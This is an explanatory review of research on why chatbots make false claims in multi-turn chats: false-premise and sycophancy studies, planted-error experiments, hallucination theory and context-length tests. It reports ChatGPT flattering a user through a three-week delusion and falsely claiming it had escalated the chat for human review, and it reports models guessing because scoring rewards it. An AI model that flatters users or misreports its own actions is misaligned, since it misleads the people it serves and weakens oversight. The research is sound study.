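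Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, measured how often models accept a false premise about a film. They held a short conversation with 12 models about each of 1,000 top-rated films from IMDb. The user checked that the model knew the film, asked for the model's favorite character and scene, and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". If the model didn't confirm such a scene, the user insisted once more.

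Subtitles and screenplays show that 11.6 percent of the films mention Hitler. On average, the models confirmed a scene in 41 percent of films after the first question and in 53 percent after the second. GPT-4.1 invented a line for *Fight Club* about Hitler crying on his mother's lap. When the researchers asked about dinosaurs instead, DeepSeek's reasoning model confirmed a reference in 84 percent of films, although only 4.5 percent mention dinosaurs.

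GPT-5 confirmed a Hitler scene in 68 percent of the films, but only 15 percent of the films it confirmed had one. Its confirmations would have been right almost as often if it had said yes to every film. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a scene in 9 percent of the films, and 37 percent of those had one. The Rochester Institute of Technology, which led the study, said in its announcement *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* that a chatbot would most likely answer correctly if asked directly whether a film such as *Good Will Hunting* refers to Hitler. But Dutta and colleagues give no error rates for direct questions about Hitler, so their figures do not show how many of the errors the premise caused.

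### Agreeing with the user

The main part of the same study comes closer to testing sycophancy. First, five models each wrote two true and two false statements about the plot of every film and of each of 1,000 popular novels from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Each model then marked the unlabeled statements true, false or unknown. When the models gave a definite answer about film statements they had written themselves, they were right between 92 and 99 percent of the time. Finally, the user told each model that two scenes in the film were personal favorites, though both were false scenes that the model itself had made up.

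| Model | Confirmed a Hitler scene after two questions | Agreed that its own made-up scenes were in the film |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.2% | Very few |
| Grok 4 | 39.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 67.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 77.3% | 64.6% |

In most of the failures, the model had marked the scene as false in the second stage. For example, DeepSeek had made up a scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which the prisoner Red tries to escape in a laundry truck. When the user called it a favorite, DeepSeek praised it as "gut-wrenching". Gemini used phrases such as "excellent choice" and "great pick" far more often than Claude did. The results for novels were similar, with Gemini and DeepSeek again the most easily misled.

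GPT-5 and Grok 4 did much better on the favorite scenes than on the Hitler question. One likely reason is that the made-up scenes contradict specific events in the plot, whereas a passing mention of Hitler is hard to rule out in a two-hour film. This would fit the results from BERT, which also made more errors when the wrong answer was already plausible. It would also fit a smaller test that used 162 of the most-cited scientific papers instead of films. The models knew these papers well and largely resisted false claims about them.

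The study does not fully isolate sycophancy. A user who names a favorite scene also presupposes that the scene exists, so the final stage combines a stated preference with a false premise. The format also changed from a yes/no checklist to open conversation. And because the researchers had no answer key for most of the statements, some of the "false" scenes may be in the films, in which case a model that agreed with the user was right. These problems are unlikely to explain why DeepSeek went from 92 percent correct on the checklist to accepting 65 percent of the false scenes, but they make the size of the effect uncertain. Companies have since replaced all five models, though newer models were not always harder to mislead. Within the GPT family, the older GPT-4o resisted best.

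### The same wrong answer from the user and from the model

*Pigeonholing* compares the effects of the user's words and the model's more directly. In one condition, the user asks a question and adds "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In the other, the transcript shows the model giving the wrong answer to the same question, often several times, and the user asks again without comment. The researchers ran ten tasks with ten models, of which GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most capable. These are the averages for those three.

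| Task | Wrong or opposing answer from the user | Wrong or opposing answer in the model's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| 43 geometry problems | Accuracy fell by 39% | Accuracy fell by 37% |
| 50 programming problems per model | Accuracy fell by 45% | Accuracy fell by 36% |
| 56 controversial claims | 18% of answers switched sides | 28% of answers switched sides |

Averaged over the two sources, accuracy fell by 38 percent in geometry and about 40 percent in programming. For the geometry problems, the researchers usually planted the model's most common wrong answer. If a model never got a problem wrong, they planted a random number between 0 and 100.

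For each model, the researchers chose 50 programming problems that it had failed on its first try, from a set of 511. The problems therefore differed between models, so their scores cannot be compared. The drops might also be smaller on problems that a model normally solves. In one condition the user suggested a wrong program once, and in the other the model's own wrong program appeared five times. The user's single suggestion still lowered scores more.

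On controversial questions, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff, the models departed from their usual side less than 5 percent of the time when no opinion was planted. Opinions planted in earlier replies attributed to the models influenced them more than opinions from the user did. A tendency to stay consistent can explain this difference, but sycophancy cannot.

The researchers tested the effect of repeated wrong replies on three small models, using multiple-choice questions in six subjects. One wrong reply in the transcript lowered accuracy by 10 to 42 percent. Five lowered it by 24 to 62 percent, an additional drop of at least 14 percent.

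When the models answered wrongly, they mostly gave the planted answer. On graduate-level science questions with four options, a model that picked a wrong option at random would match the planted one a third of the time. After a single suggestion from the user, the share of wrong answers that matched it ranged from 35 percent for Gemma-2-2B, close to chance, to 89 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. After ten wrong replies in the transcript, all seven small models matched the planted answer in at least 75 percent of their errors. Their answers also became less varied, as if they had become more certain.

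A model's performance on a question without a planted answer was a poor predictor of its performance with one. This is hard to reconcile with the models' strong resistance when asked about famous scientific papers, though that test was small and the science questions required reasoning as well as recall. In later experiments, training on examples with planted errors reduced the loss of accuracy.

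### A three-week conversation

The longest published example of a user and a chatbot building on a false idea is a conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of an August 2025 New York Times investigation, describes the conversation based on its full transcript. Over 21 days in May 2025, Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and received more than a million in reply.

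Brooks first asked ChatGPT to explain pi. He then remarked that current ways of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member who read the transcript, sees this as the point where the replies changed from mostly accurate to flattering. ChatGPT soon told Brooks that the two of them had created a revolutionary mathematical framework. Later it claimed to have used the framework to break the encryption that protects global payments.

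Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT told him each time that it was. He eventually described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". After he confronted ChatGPT with this estimate, it said that none of it was real, as Michigan Public (2026) also reported.

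The Times then gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the conversation to see how they would have continued it. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages and ended with one from Brooks. Wherever the excerpt started, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the work and had not eaten that day, both affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

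Gemini rejected the discovery when Brooks described it in a new chat, but went along with it when given part of the transcript. The Times attributes the difference to Gemini seeing the whole story fresh in the new chat, whereas the story had built up piece by piece in the original one. The comparison is suggestive, but the final messages also differed. In the new chat, Brooks asked Gemini to judge the discovery. In the other test, the final message was about skipping a meal and did not ask whether the discovery was real. The Times also does not say which version of Gemini Brooks used. A stricter test would give the same model his request for a reality check many times, with and without the excerpt.

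Brooks's case only partly supports the idea that the user planted the falsehood. Brooks supplied a vague idea and a lot of enthusiasm, but ChatGPT made the specific claims about encryption and wrote more than 90 percent of the words. When Brooks laid out the same claims to Gemini in a single message, Gemini did not defer to him. This suggests that the accumulated transcript, including ChatGPT's own praise, influenced ChatGPT more than Brooks's beliefs did.

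After the delusion ended, Brooks made a simpler false assumption, that ChatGPT could report their conversation to OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), which analyzes the same transcript, describes how he told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the conversation. ChatGPT said it would escalate the matter for internal review. Hours later, it told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no way to do this. It had invented a report that fit Brooks's assumption, as it had invented cases for Schwartz two years earlier.

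### When following the user is right

A model that rejected every doubtful premise would be of little use. Someone writing a novel in which Telford built a bridge on the Moon wants help with the story, not a correction. Similarly, a good answer about the plot of *The Man in the High Castle* has to accept that Germany won the Second World War. Schwartz's first request was also legitimate; the fault lay in presenting invented cases as real. Lawyers have to argue for one side, and Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

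Users also know many things that a model does not, such as what happened at a meeting or which version of a program they are running. *Pigeonholing* points out that following answers in the transcript does not reduce accuracy when those answers are correct. But a model has to infer from the text whether a premise is a fact, a mistake or part of a story. Brooks thought he was doing mathematics, while Toner compares chatbots to improvisational actors who keep adding to a scene. She says that by that point in the story, advice to take a break and get some sleep would not have fit the plot.

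Resisting false premises can also lead a model to reject true ones. Dutta and colleagues' rates imply that GPT-5 wrongly confirmed a Hitler reference in about 65 percent of the films that had none, compared with about 7 percent for Claude Opus 4. But Claude also confirmed only 30 percent of the real references, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5.

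## The view that falsehoods come from gaps in knowledge, which differ between related subtopics

A model may state a falsehood late in a chat because it never had the answer. On this view, the user starts with questions the model can answer, asks for more detail each time, and eventually reaches one it can't. If so, a false answer would have been just as likely in a new chat, whereas in both earlier explanations it results from something the model or the user wrote in the transcript.

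### Later questions are often harder

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who designed the Menai Suspension Bridge in Wales, when it opened, how workers raised its chains, which foundry supplied the iron, and who the site foreman was. Thousands of web pages name Telford as the designer, but the foreman's name might appear in only one local history. If a model answers these questions correctly 99, 98, 80, 50 and 10 percent of the time (invented numbers), its error rate rises from 1 to 90 percent during the chat, even if the earlier turns have no effect. A user who gets four good answers and then a false one may think the long chat caused the error, but the model would get the foreman's name wrong just as often in a new chat.

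Harder questions could account for some or all of the rise in false claims over HalluHard's three turns. But a narrower question isn't always harder. In the programming conversations, where errors became less common, a model could often answer a follow-up about one function from code already in the transcript.

Models fabricate even without earlier turns to mislead them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three separate attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. For the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth",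 Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

The answers about the birthday also varied between attempts, as one would expect from guesses. In *Pigeonholing*, by contrast, models with a wrong answer planted in the transcript mostly repeated it. Sampling many replies to the same question could therefore help distinguish a gap in knowledge from an effect of the transcript, although a model can also make the same wrong guess every time.

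### Why models get rare facts wrong

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well will sometimes fabricate, even if its training text contains no errors. They also showed why the rate should differ between types of fact. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know".

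The argument compares generating a statement with judging one. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count it as judging a statement true whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem then says that

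error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements really occur. Training on text prediction pushes δ toward zero, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability could predict the text better by rescaling them.

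For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as false, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate on the test is 0.5. With |V| = 1 and δ = 0, the model should by the formula state a wrong date at least 1 − 1/364 of the time. The actual rate is 364/365, and both round to 99.7 percent.

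Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing in this way by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people mentioned only once, roughly 20 percent of further statements will be about people who aren't in the sample. A model trained on the sample should therefore make up birthdays at least about 20 percent of the time when asked for them. The exact bound subtracts a few corrections, which shrink as the sample grows, and is about 18 percent for 100 million statements and a well-calibrated model. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text.

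The bound applies only to a model that has been trained on text but not yet trained further. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, so later training could in principle remove the errors. Fabrication also has causes other than rarity. The titles of books and articles tend to appear in several places, such as an author's web page and other papers' reference lists, yet models are known for inventing titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

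### Why models guess instead of declining

A gap in knowledge leads to a fabrication only if the model answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little.

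Subtracting points for errors changes when a model should guess. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model's chance of being right is p, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of three points, it should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

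The researchers illustrated the problem with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. They had a model answer each question twice and decline to answer if the two disagreed. Judging from their scores for GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent of questions. But it also cut right answers from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

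They also told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about the penalties for wrong answers in advance. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. The experiment shows that models guess too much and that ordinary scoring rewards them for it. It is less certain how much of the guessing comes from the scoring, because the researchers did not train any models under different scoring rules.

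### Knowing one part of a subject but not the next

People often learn a subject in a sensible order, so someone who can explain a bridge's construction in detail probably also knows when it opened. What a language model knows depends much more on how often facts appear in its training text. Programming languages are a good example because the tasks are similar across languages but the amount of public code differs greatly. This table gives the share of replies in HalluHard that contained an invented package, function or argument.

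| Model | Python | R | Elixir | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 30% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 47% | 62% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 49% | 60% | 83% | 80% |

Python, by far the most common of the four languages, had the lowest error rate in 15 of the 17 model setups tested. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because models fabricate more about niche subjects. The languages differ in other ways too, but GPT-5 made things up twice as often in Elixir as in Python, and someone who had seen it write good Python would have little warning of this.

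A model can know even a single fact in one direction but not the other. Suppose a guidebook's entry for a footbridge names its engineer. Training on that entry makes the model more likely to produce the engineer's name after the bridge's name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that this does not directly train the model to produce the bridge's name after the engineer's. The model may therefore be able to say who designed the bridge but not what the engineer designed. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse.

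The reversal curse still affects models that learn only by predicting the next word. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that training a simplified model in one direction gives the right answer to the reverse question no advantage over the wrong ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by changing the training, for instance by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in.

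However, these methods do not seem to turn the two directions into one piece of knowledge. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two of the methods on four benchmarks. A model could answer the reverse question only if its training had explicitly made it predict the name the question asks for. Measurements inside the models suggest that they store each direction separately. If so, developers can fix particular reversals, but a right answer in one direction still doesn't guarantee a right answer in the other.

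### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

Chat models sometimes decline to answer, so some mechanism must determine when they do. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They searched for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that go with a particular concept, and traced how these features affect each other.

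Researchers tested a model with a made-up person, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual labels for user and assistant, the model wrote "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologized and said it had no record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

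The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they turned on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several features that had been active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Suppressing them enough made the model decline to name a paper. The model said it couldn't name a paper when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous co-author of the study.

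The mechanism would explain why fabrications turn up in the middle of a conversation that is going well. When a user asks about an obscure detail of Telford's life, the question still contains a name the model recognizes, so the default refusal may stay off. But the evidence comes from a few examples in one older model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their methods give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The examples are also single questions, so they don't show whether several turns about Michael Batkin would make the model treat his name as known.

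### Obscure facts, invented facts and real sources

A separate test in HalluHard supports the idea that partial familiarity is a problem. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions on art, research, geography, history and science. In art and research, they used the same question templates for items that did not exist and for real but obscure ones, such as works from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and for the gallery that represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, an artist they had made up.

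The models tended to guess about obscure items but were more likely to decline to answer about invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a guess about an obscure item has a chance of being right because the training text contains some trace of it, whereas it contains no trace of an invented item. This matches the contrast between Karpathy and Batkin. It also means that testing a chatbot with an obviously fake name is a poor way to show whether it will admit ignorance about a real one.

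The effect of reasoning before answering differed between models. GPT-5.2 declined to answer much more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, but the two DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

The main HalluHard benchmark shows a similar gap inside individual sources. This table separates bad references from unsupported claims when models answered the research questions without web search.

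| Model | Reference false or misdescribed | Claim not supported by a correct reference | Either problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 47% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 84% |

The middle column is the overall failure rate minus the rate for bad references. It implies that when a model cited a real paper correctly, the paper failed to support the claim about two thirds of the time for GPT-5.2 and about three quarters of the time for Opus 4.5. Even allowing for the judge's strict standard, a correct reference was clearly not a sign that the model had the paper's contents right.

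Fan and colleagues think the reason is again how often the information appears. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but the details of its method may appear only in the full text. The programming results fit this explanation, since models more often misused functions than invented whole packages. A user who only checks whether a cited paper exists will therefore miss many of the errors.

### What five right answers tell you

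People naturally trust a source more after it has been right several times. How much they should do so depends on whether the earlier questions were as hard as the next one. Suppose a user has no idea whether a chatbot gets 30 or 90 percent of obscure facts right and considers the two equally likely. Its expected accuracy on an obscure question is then 60 percent. The user asks five questions about well-documented facts, which the chatbot would answer correctly 98 percent of the time in either case. The chance of five right answers is

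0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

whether the chatbot is good or bad at obscure facts. Getting all five right therefore gives the user no reason to favor one possibility over the other, and the expected accuracy on a sixth, obscure question is still 60 percent.

A model that knows more of the obscure facts probably does slightly better on familiar ones too. The second row of this table allows for that, and the third shows what would happen if the first five questions were also obscure.

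| First five questions | Chance of five right if accuracy on obscure facts is 30% | Chance of five right if it is 90% | Expected accuracy on the sixth question afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented, 98% accuracy in both cases | 0.90 | 0.90 | 60% |
| Well documented, 97% and 99% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.95 | 62% |
| Obscure | 0.002 | 0.59 | 90% |

Five right answers to obscure questions would be strong evidence, because a chatbot with 30 percent accuracy would almost never get all five right. But a user who knows little about the subject can't easily tell which questions are obscure or whether the answers were right.

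In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found false information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the 477 participants believed they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question.

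Some participants could also check the answer by clicking a button. Nearly half of them did, and trust fell only among those who clicked. A small warning icon did not reduce trust by itself. People who choose to check may already be more skeptical, so the button may not explain all of the difference. The experiment also used only one question, so it doesn't measure how much trust builds up over several right answers. But it shows that style can raise trust when there is no record of accuracy, and a chatbot can sound just as conversational about a fact it has made up.

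### Do answerable questions make a model less likely to decline?

A run of right answers may affect the model as well as the user. If the transcript contains many confidently answered questions, the model may give another confident answer when it should say that it doesn't know. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, with a search tool.

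For each of several questions with no proper answer, the researchers built conversations of one to nine turns that ended with that question. Some of these final questions were about the future, such as who will win an election decades from now. Others had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or left out necessary information, such as whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state. A good reply would admit uncertainty, correct the premise or ask what the user meant. The earlier questions were all answerable in one version of the conversation, all unanswerable in another, and a mix of both in a third.

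GPT-4o-mini became less likely to decline the final question as the number of earlier answerable questions grew. It also declined less often after a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. After a run of unanswerable questions, it declined about as often or slightly more often. The final question was equally unanswerable in every version, so the earlier turns affected whether the model admitted it had no answer, and the lack of an answer cannot explain the difference.

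This is evidence of priming, but only for one model and for questions that nobody could answer as asked. Obscure facts differ because an answer exists and the model may have partly learned it. GPT-4o-mini also scored its own replies. It agreed with a human on 84 of 100 sampled replies, and the human counted fewer of the 100 as refusals. The search tool may also have contributed to the result, since search alone lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on the full set of unanswerable questions from 54 to 48 percent. A more direct test would end each conversation with a real but obscure question and turn search off.

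Declining to answer also seems to be easier to disrupt than answering correctly. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) compares medical questions that give all the options at once with versions that introduce them over several turns. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, spreading out the options lowered accuracy by an average of 16.4 percentage points and the rate of correct refusals by 32.4 points. The later turns kept suggesting wrong answers, so this tests pressure from the user, not the effect of a run of easy questions. But it supports the same combined explanation, in which the gap in knowledge was there from the start and the conversation made the model less likely to decline.

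### When the answer is right in a new chat

A gap in knowledge cannot explain a false answer to a question that the model reliably gets right in a new chat. A single right answer could be a lucky guess. But if a model gives the correct date in 95 of 100 new chats and in only 40 of 100 replies after a certain transcript, the model must have had the information, and the transcript must have kept the model from using it.

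Several experiments come close to this pattern. One is Zhang and colleagues' new-session checks, though a habit of answering "no" may explain some of GPT-4's rejections. Şenol's math problems avoid that weakness because they don't have yes/no answers. Mistral-7B solved more of them without its own earlier replies, although its knowledge from training was the same both times.

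## Is it what the transcript says, or how long it is?

When Şenol removed the model's replies from the transcript, the transcript also became shorter, and Mistral-7B might have solved more problems for that reason alone. Long conversations may lower accuracy whatever they contain, or models may do worse when a user supplies information a little at a time. In either case, a model could give a false answer late in a chat without an earlier falsehood causing it. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what the earlier turns say but not their length, or by adding length without adding anything false.

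### Longer inputs and piecemeal questions

The best evidence for an effect of length comes from inputs padded with filler. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave models the facts of a problem, then filler, then the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent.

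Even blank spaces lowered accuracy. In one example, the researchers stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, added 25,000 spaces and asked for x3. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2. Without the spaces it answered 146. Accuracy also fell when the researchers blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question had changed.

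The effect was much less consistent in commercial models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on math word problems and 1 point on exam questions. Gemini gained 6 points on the math problems, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on the exam questions. These are all older models, and a user rarely sends thousands of spaces, but the experiment shows that extra length can lower accuracy even when the added text contains no errors.

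Splitting a question across several messages has a larger and more consistent effect. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) split instructions for six kinds of task into pieces. For example, a math problem about a man who renovates a house became five messages, which gave the purchase price, the repair costs and the rise in value one at a time. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39 percent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100.

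| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97 | 89 | 73 |
| Database queries | 93 | 87 | 46 |
| Calls to software tools | 95 | 99 | 63 |
| Captions for tables | 55 | 54 | 29 |
| Math word problems | 92 | 90 | 71 |
| Summaries of documents | 27 | 27 | 13 |

The single-message column shows that the new wording is not the main cause. Averaged over all the models, scores there were 95 percent of those for the original instruction.

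Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to a model's best run, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, ability fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent. When the instruction came in pieces, a typical model's good and bad runs were about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did varied widely from one run to the next.

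Length is unlikely to explain this, because most of the conversations fit within 8,000 tokens. In a smaller test with 31 instructions, splitting each instruction into just two pieces widened the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 19 points to 49, and splitting it into eight widened the gap to 71.

Laban and colleagues mainly blame early guesses. The models often proposed a complete answer before the user had given all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer in later turns. If they are right, part of the harm from piecemeal conversation comes from what the model wrote. But the two conditions differ in length, in how the information arrives, and in whether the transcript contains the model's own attempts, so comparing them cannot separate these causes.

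In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) asked eight models the same travel questions both alone and at the end of a prepared conversation with a travel assistant. All eight were less accurate in the conversation, even though it contained no planted errors. After further tests, the researchers attributed most of the gap to the conversation having multiple turns, and some of it to the assistant's assigned role and the instructions for using tools.

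In one example, the user wanted the last train that would arrive before sunset, which the prompt gave as 7:57 pm. Given the question on its own, the model chose the right train, which left at 5:59 pm. In the conversation, the sunset time was still in its instructions and no one had misled it, but it said that sunset was at 9:20 pm and recommended a train that arrived at 9:27 pm.

### The same length with more errors

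Other experiments hold the length of the conversation fixed and vary the number of errors in it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that requires almost no knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

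Some failures over many turns are to be expected. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing t turns without an error is pᵗ. That chance falls to one half after

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

turns, or about 69 turns at 99 percent accuracy and 14 turns at 95 percent. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had less than an even chance of a perfect record within 15 turns. However, the models also became less accurate on individual turns as the conversation went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline did not come simply from carrying an old mistake forward.

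To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones and varied the share that were wrong, starting from zero. They kept the number of turns and the format the same in every version and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after a history with no errors, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

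Length alone reduced accuracy much less in larger models. After an error-free history, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100. But they too became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is related to in-context learning. Larger models are better at continuing the pattern in their input, which here included mistakes.

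Reasoning models did not show the effect. The versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were about as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The researchers give two possible reasons. Developers train these models by rewarding correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn separately. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to work step by step or to check their answers did not fully remove the effect.

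It is unclear how widely this relief applies. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models did. The difference may be that an earlier reply in the running-total task is just a number, which a model can easily ignore. In the piecemeal conversations, the reasoning models' replies were about a third longer than other models', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that a model could later confuse with the user's requirements.

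The running-total experiment separates content from length better than a comparison between long and short chats can. Its main weakness is that the errors were artificial and appeared in a highly repetitive conversation. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of AI agents, including one about online shopping. In such tasks, an error can change the outside world as well as the transcript. If an agent orders the wrong item, deleting the record does not cancel the order. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments with prepared histories and no outside environment cannot separate the effect of a recorded error from the effect of its consequences.

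### Faulty histories and factual questions

The most direct test on factual answers is *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 801 questions about medicine, finance and law that each call for about a paragraph in reply. The researchers wrote the 300 finance questions themselves and took the rest from existing collections. They put each question to the models alone and also at the end of a conversation of two to five turns, in which the model had answered the earlier questions itself. An automated judge then split each answer into single statements and compared them with a reference answer. One score measured how well the answer agreed with the reference facts, and another measured how much it contradicted them.

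Most models' answers agreed less with the reference and contradicted it more at the end of a conversation, but the average change could be small. Qwen-2.5-7B's agreement score fell from 19.9 to 17.7 out of 100, and its contradiction score rose from 3.5 to 3.8. The agreement scores are low partly because long answers contain many statements that the short reference neither supports nor contradicts.

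Length did not seem to cause the extra contradictions. When the researchers gave Qwen-2.5-7B more of the earlier conversation, its answers became wordier, but its agreement score fell only slightly and its contradiction score showed no clear relationship with length.

Changing the content had a larger effect. For 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with correct answers they had written from reliable sources. Qwen-2.5-7B then did better than it had after its own replies, and better than when it received only the final question. Earlier turns can therefore improve an answer if they are correct. Some of this improvement may be due to useful facts in the new replies rather than the absence of errors.

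The researchers then took 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well when asked alone, without contradicting the reference, and changed only the turn just before the final question. That turn contained either correct but unrelated information, an unrelated error, or an error related to the question. Agreement with the reference fell and contradictions rose from each version to the next, and related errors had by far the largest effect.

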